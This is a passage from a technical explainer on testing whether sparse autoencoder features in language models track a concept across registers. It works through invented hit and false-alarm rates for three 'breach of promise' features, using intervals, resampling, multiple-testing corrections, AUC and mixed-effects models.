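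Small changes to a phrase can also switch off many features. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow", before the noun. Typically, 20 to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun went silent, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the loss grew with each adjective. The main results come from a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, but larger models showed broadly similar patterns.

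Absorption probably explains only part of this, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, lost features in much the same way. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features were detectable at an earlier layer of the same run, usually on the noun itself, so some of the information may have been present before the layer the researchers tested. Of these features, about 80% had values near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. The features with near-zero values were not necessarily close to firing, because for JumpReLU SAEs the researchers counted any value between $-\tau_i$ and $\tau_i$ as near zero, which includes values far below the threshold.

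If rewriting a news report as a statute switches off 40% of the features active on a noun, that loss is no larger than a few adjectives can cause. The figure covers all features active on the noun, many of which may have nothing to do with its meaning, so it isn't a miss rate for a concept.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper to a prompt caused larger recurring changes in SAE features than small edits to its words and punctuation did. They tested 1,000 English prompts on 27 SAEs from eight language models, measuring the features at the same token each time, and the result held in all 27 SAEs. The changes were also systematic. On new variants of a prompt, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features picked at random from the same candidates.

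Mei and Ma looked only at features chosen because they changed, and averaged increases and decreases in activation together, so their results don't show how often a feature goes silent. But they suggest an extra control for register tests. A statute usually has numbered sections, headings and definitions, so it differs from a news report in layout as well as language. Putting the news report into the same numbered layout without changing its wording would show whether the layout alone silences the feature.

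## Calculating a verdict from firing rates

Once researchers have suitable texts and have checked that a flaw in the test isn't why a feature fails to fire, they can work out what the feature responds to mostly by subtracting firing rates. The example below uses invented numbers to follow one test from the first counts to the finished label.

### Three features with the same label

A researcher is testing three features of an SAE, all labelled "breach of promise". In English law the phrase once meant a lawsuit over a broken engagement, so the researcher defines the concept before collecting texts. A text contains the concept if someone in it fails to do what they promised, whatever words the text uses. In each of three registers, the researcher tests each feature on 200 English texts that contain the concept and 200 that don't.

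| Feature | Web: hits / false alarms | Legal: hits / false alarms | Literary: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| C | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.02 |

Suppose the researcher had skipped most of this work and only compared legal texts about broken promises with unrelated web texts. Subtracting the web false-alarm rate from the legal hit rate gives

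- A: 0.86 − 0.04 = 0.82
- B: 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84
- C: 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87

All three look like good features for broken promises, but A ranks last even though it is the only one that works in every register. The comparison varies both register and concept, so a feature can score well by responding to either.

### Subtracting within each register

The remedy is to take both rates from the same register $r$:

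$$D_r = H_r - F_r$$

A feature that tracks the concept perfectly has a difference of 1, and a feature that is unrelated to it has a difference of about 0. In the table, a spread is the largest value minus the smallest.

| Feature | Web | Legal | Literary | Mean difference | Spread of differences | Spread of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
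| B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

A is a concept feature because its mean difference is high, at 0.81. Its differences vary little between registers, so it doesn't fail in any of them.

B's mean difference of 0.02 shows that it doesn't track broken promises, but the same is true of nearly every feature in the SAE, including those that never fire. B is a context detector because it fires on 88% of legal texts without a broken promise but on no more than 8% of other texts without one.

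C's mean difference of 0.34 does not represent its difference in any of the three registers. A feature with a difference of 0.34 in every register would have the same mean, but it would be a weak concept feature. The spread of C's differences, 0.76, shows that C is context-bound.

With more registers, a failure in one of them lowers the mean less. If a feature has a difference of 0.85 in nine registers and 0.05 in a tenth, its mean is still 0.77, so it's worth reporting the smallest difference too.

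Pooling all the registers can reintroduce the original mistake. Suppose 160 of the 200 texts with the concept are legal and 40 are from the web, while 40 of the 200 texts without it are legal and 160 are from the web. Feature B then has a hit rate of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24, a difference of 0.52, although the difference within each register is 0.04 or less. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoided this by dividing their prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length, and calculating everything within each group. When they pooled the groups for a task, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the association between a feature and the model's output.

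### Is A worse on novels?

A's hit rate falls from 0.90 on web texts to 0.82 on literary ones. If the texts are independent, the standard error of the fall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} = 0.034$$

The 95% interval is the fall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.2 to 14.8 percentage points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

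Matched texts allow a more precise comparison. Suppose each web text has a literary version about the same broken promise. A fires on both versions in 156 pairs, on neither in 12, on only the web version in 24 and on only the literary version in 8. The fall is still 16 out of 200, but the uncertainty now comes from the 32 pairs in which the versions disagree:

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{24 + 8 - \frac{(24-8)^2}{200}} = 0.028$$

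The interval narrows to between 2.6 and 13.4 points. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.008 for a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, assuming both versions were equally likely to be the one that fails. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which compares methods for showing which parts of an image a neural network relied on, uses this test for its yes-or-no measure.

So A probably does miss more broken promises in novels, but it can still count as a concept feature. The verdict depends on how well A separates text with a broken promise from text without one in each register. In novels, the difference in firing rates is 0.77, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.83. Even at the low end, A is 71 percentage points more likely to fire on a novel with a broken promise than on one without.

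Whether a gap in firing rates is detectable depends heavily on the number of texts. With 20,000 texts of each kind, a test would detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.89, even though a difference that small would hardly matter. With only 20 of each, it would not detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.70, so a finding of "no significant difference between registers" would reflect the small sample.

Feature C's difference of 0.09 on web texts has an interval of 0.04 to 0.14, so C does respond slightly to broken promises on the web. Reading the 24 web texts on which it fired might show why, since some of them may quote contracts. But C misses 88% of cases on the web, so it is of no use as a detector there.

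It is therefore better to decide before the test how large a difference counts. A researcher might require the low end of the interval for $D_r$ to be above 0.5 in every register. A meets this requirement, but C does not. Someone who plans to monitor fiction might set a stricter one, because A misses 18% of the literary texts, compared with 10% of the web texts.

### Resampling texts and features

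The intervals above treat the 200 texts in each group as independent, which they may not be. If the literary texts are five passages from each of 40 novels, A may miss several passages from the same novel for the same reason. When texts come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the factor is 1.34. If the web texts are grouped the same way, five to a site, the first interval for A's fall widens to between −1.1 and 17.1 points, so the fall is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Several rewrites of one original also form a group.

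A bootstrap deals with this without a formula. The researcher draws 40 novels at random from the 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, does the same for the websites, and recalculates the fall. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Drawing texts at random is enough for a claim about feature A, but a claim about features in general, such as "features miss more in Serbian", requires drawing features too, because they are also a sample. Karne drew features at random 10,000 times, keeping all of a feature's sentences together. This gave an interval of 26.6 to 33.8% for the Serbian miss rate at layer 53. At layer 16, where a few features supply many of the feature-sentence pairs, the interval was 15.8 to 28.2%. Drawing individual pairs gave the same conclusions but narrower intervals, because it counts every pair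 as independent evidence. To compare the two Serbian scripts, Karne calculated both miss rates from the same draw, so that an unlucky draw affected them equally.

These intervals come from resampling the features while keeping the same sentences, so they don't measure how much the results would change with another 300 sentences. Resampling both features and sentences in each repetition would account for both sources of random variation.

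Resampling can also test a label's stability. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled a collection of images 100 times and chose a new label for each neuron every time. For each neuron, they then collected the most common labels until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. A neuron with six labels in its set has a less stable label than a neuron with only one.

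But resampling can't add a register that the collection lacks. If the corpus is housing law, a feature that detects statutes might be labelled "eviction" in every resample, so a label that is an artefact of the corpus can look stable.

### Choosing on some texts and testing on others

A researcher who searches 16,384 features for the one with the highest hit rate will probably choose one that is partly good and partly lucky. Yan and colleagues calculated how much the luck can matter. They studied a single neuron and many possible labels, but the argument also covers a single label and many features. With $n$ texts that contain the concept and $m$ candidates, there is at least a 95% probability that every measured hit rate is within

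$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 200 texts, this margin is 9.6 points for one feature and 18.3 points for 16,384. These are worst-case margins, which is why they are wider than the intervals above. The logarithm means that searching costs less than one might expect. About 730 texts would bring the margin for all 16,384 features back down to 9.6 points.

The simpler solution is to choose the feature on one set of texts and measure its rates on another. Guo and colleagues chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. Passages from the same book should all go in the same set, as should rewrites of the same original. The texts used for choosing should also cover every register equally, or the choice will favour the registers it was based on, as Karne's selection favoured English and Russian.

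*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided its data into three sets, for training the SAEs, naming the features and testing the names. It used four layers from two small Pythia models. It named each feature after the next token that was most over-represented where the feature fired, relative to that token's overall frequency. In each layer, it ablated each of the 150 features with the strongest associations to see whether the model became worse at predicting the named token in particular.

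This happened for 45% of the 405 features that could be compared with a control (24% to 58%, depending on the layer), and for 0.5% of control features that were about as active. The names therefore carried information, but the second test did not support the names of more than half of even the most strongly associated features. Those names could still be right, because the second test can miss real effects.

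The controls are worth copying in a test of registers. A researcher could pick some features that fire about as often as A but have unrelated labels, and calculate their differences on the same texts. If many of those differences also reached 0.8, the two sets of texts would have to differ in something other than broken promises.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

If a researcher tests all 16,384 features in an SAE at the usual 5% level and none of them is related to promises, about 819 will still pass. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature needs a p-value below about 3 in a million. A's differences would pass easily. C's difference on web texts has a p-value of about 0.0006, which is convincing for a feature chosen in advance but not for one picked out of 16,384.

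The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results, usually to 5 or 10%. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $k$ is its place in the order and $q$ is the chosen share. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. Guo and colleagues applied this method within each task. *ICE* (2026), which evaluates explanations of language models in several languages, uses it with $q$ at 10%.

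The choice of correction for multiple tests can decide a borderline case. Comparing hit rates between every pair of registers for A, B and C takes nine tests. Four of the gaps, all involving B or C in legal texts, are very large. A's fall between web and literary texts has the next smallest p-value, 0.021 if the texts are independent. Under Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, the threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.028, so the fall is significant. It is not significant under Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false discovery and sets the threshold at 0.01. This is another reason to base the verdict on the size of the gap.

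Correlated features make the problem harder, because one may predict the concept only through its correlation with another. To address this, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs, which gives every feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the concept. The method accepts a feature only if it predicts the concept better than its copy does by a wide enough margin. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the method accepted 129 features.

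Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no information relevant to the task, but a feature can also fail because its signal was too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. The guarantee also assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes values that are mostly zero. An accepted feature may still be a poor detector. Six of the ten highest-ranked features fired on about two-thirds of the sentences or more, so they must fire on many sentences of both kinds.

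Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help when an effect is real but means less than it seems to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found "significant" brain activity because they had deliberately left out the correction. The 2025 paper repeats the idea with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model with random weights. Many of the model's activations correlated at the 5% level with whether the review was positive. The researchers expect a correction to remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the same model's activations did better than chance, probably because even a random network passes on some information about which words a sentence contains.

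They recommend also running the whole analysis on a model with random weights. An SAE trained on such a model could have a feature that responds to the word "promise". If that SAE's best feature also had a difference of 0.8 on these texts, the texts would be measuring vocabulary.

A check that takes less computation is to shuffle which texts are labeled as having the concept, separately within each register, and recalculate the differences. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles are enough to get below 5% for one feature. Reaching the Bonferroni level for 16,384 features would take more than 300,000. Recording only the largest difference among all the features in each shuffle is quicker. A real feature's unshuffled difference should exceed nearly all of these maximums.

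### How strongly the feature fires

Counting firings ignores activation strength, which could change the verdict on B. B fires on 92% of legal texts with a broken promise and 88% of those without. If its activation is always at least 8 when it fires on the first group and never above 3 on the second, then B does distinguish broken promises in legal writing, but the threshold for counting a firing is too low to show the difference.

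The AUC (also called AUROC) would show this because it uses the activation values. B's AUC on legal texts is 0.92 with the full values, but 0.52, barely better than guessing, if they are reduced to on and off. B's firing would still mark a text as legal, but the strength of its activation would make it a context-bound feature for broken promises. The AUC needs to be calculated separately for each register, because a pooled AUC also compares legal texts that have the concept with web texts that lack it.

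Anyone who uses the feature as a monitor still has to choose a cut-off. One approach is to set it separately for each register, at the value that only 1% of texts without the concept exceed, and then report the hit rate on new texts. This works only if the operator knows each text's register. It also makes sense to try several cut-offs, because a single one can favour a particular answer. *ICE* shows a similar effect when it varies how much of the text an explanation covers. For GPT-2 on German text, attention-based explanations scored 47% and gradient-based ones 55% when each covered a tenth of the text, but 67% and 42% when each covered half.

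The AUC and the difference $D_r$ can both miss a label that is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested both for this weakness under other names, and both failed because their scores hardly changed when the concept was rare.

Suppose A responds to any betrayal, including a friend repeating a secret they never promised to keep. Few of the 200 texts without a broken promise will describe one, so A's false-alarm rate stays low and the label "breach of promise" looks right. The solution is to include near misses, such as kept promises, broken laws and betrayals without a promise, and to report the false-alarm rate on them separately.

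A test set with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept also understates the problem of false alarms. If one legal text in 1,000 describes a broken promise, A would probably fire on it, but also on about 60 of the others. The F1 score and the correlation between activation and concept, which both passed the paper's tests, reflect this problem if the researcher calculates them at a realistic frequency of the concept.

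Even so, drawing the texts at random from a corpus would be wasteful. If one text in 1,000 has the concept, the formula that Yan and colleagues give for the AUC implies that 400 texts, half with the concept and half without, are as informative as about 100,000 random ones. It is more efficient to build a balanced set and then adjust the results for how rare the concept is.

### When there are many registers

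With three registers, a table of rates is enough. With twenty, some will have few texts, and the largest and smallest differences will owe a lot to chance. A mixed-effects model estimates all of them together. If $c$ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, the model for one feature is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{fires})}{1 - P(\text{fires})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + u_r + v_r c + w_s$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the feature's general tendency to fire, and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the concept. Each register $r$ has its own tendency to make the feature fire, $u_r$, and its own adjustment to the concept's effect, $v_r$. The last term, $w_s$, accounts for some sets $s$ of matched texts making the feature fire more readily than others.

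The model has a counterpart for each of the three numbers in the worked example. A concept feature has a large $\beta_1$ and little variation in $v_r$. A context detector has a $\beta_1$ near zero and a lot of variation in $u_r$. A context-bound feature has a lot of variation in $v_r$. The model also pulls the estimates for registers with few texts towards the average, which stops a register with ten texts from looking exceptional by chance. It can't reliably estimate variation between registers from only three registers.

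The left side of the equation is a log-odds, and effects on that scale can be misleading. For C, the concept's effect is about three times as large in legal texts (4.9) as in web texts (1.5) or literary texts (1.7). In percentage points it is about ten times as large, because the log-odds scale magnifies differences between small rates such as 0.12 and 0.03. The researcher should convert the results back to hit and false-alarm rates before giving a verdict.

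### Writing the result into the label

Karne points out that a label may name the right concept and still omit the range over which the feature tracks it. The three features could have these labels instead:

- **A:** Breach of promise. Tested in English. Misses 10% of cases in web texts, 14% in legal texts and 18% in literary texts. False alarms: 4 to 6%.
- **B:** Legal writing, as opposed to web or literary writing. Tested in English. Fires on 90% of legal texts and 7% of the others, with or without a broken promise.
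- **C:** Breach of promise in legal texts. Tested in English. Misses 10% of cases in legal texts, 88% in web texts and 90% in literary texts. False alarms: 2 to 6%.

B's new label still goes slightly beyond the evidence. The researcher didn't test academic or official writing, and B might respond to any formal prose, so the label lists the registers used for comparison. A's label likewise doesn't cover conversation or other languages, where A's behavior is unknown.

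A fuller record would add the number of texts, the definition of the concept, the cut-off, the model, layer and SAE, and 95% intervals. With 200 texts per register, the intervals for A's miss rates are 7 to 15% for web texts, 10 to 19% for legal texts and 13 to 24% for literary texts.

These labels describe when a feature fires. Its effect on the model's output needs a separate test, such as swapping the feature's values between texts, because firing can be a poor guide to effect. Guo and colleagues used the association between a feature's activation and the model's output to predict whether switching the feature off would make an answer more or less likely. The predictions had the right direction in only 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions based on the model's gradients. This may be partly because the association used only the last token, so it predicted no change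 for features that don't fire there.

Few directories have the resources to test every feature fully. Karne suggests two steps that take less work, though neither has been validated. The program that writes the labels could draw its strongest examples from several languages, and it could flag any feature that responds inconsistently to texts with the same meaning. Both steps would also work for registers, given a collection of matched texts, and an auditor could at least use the flags to decide which labels to test before relying on them.
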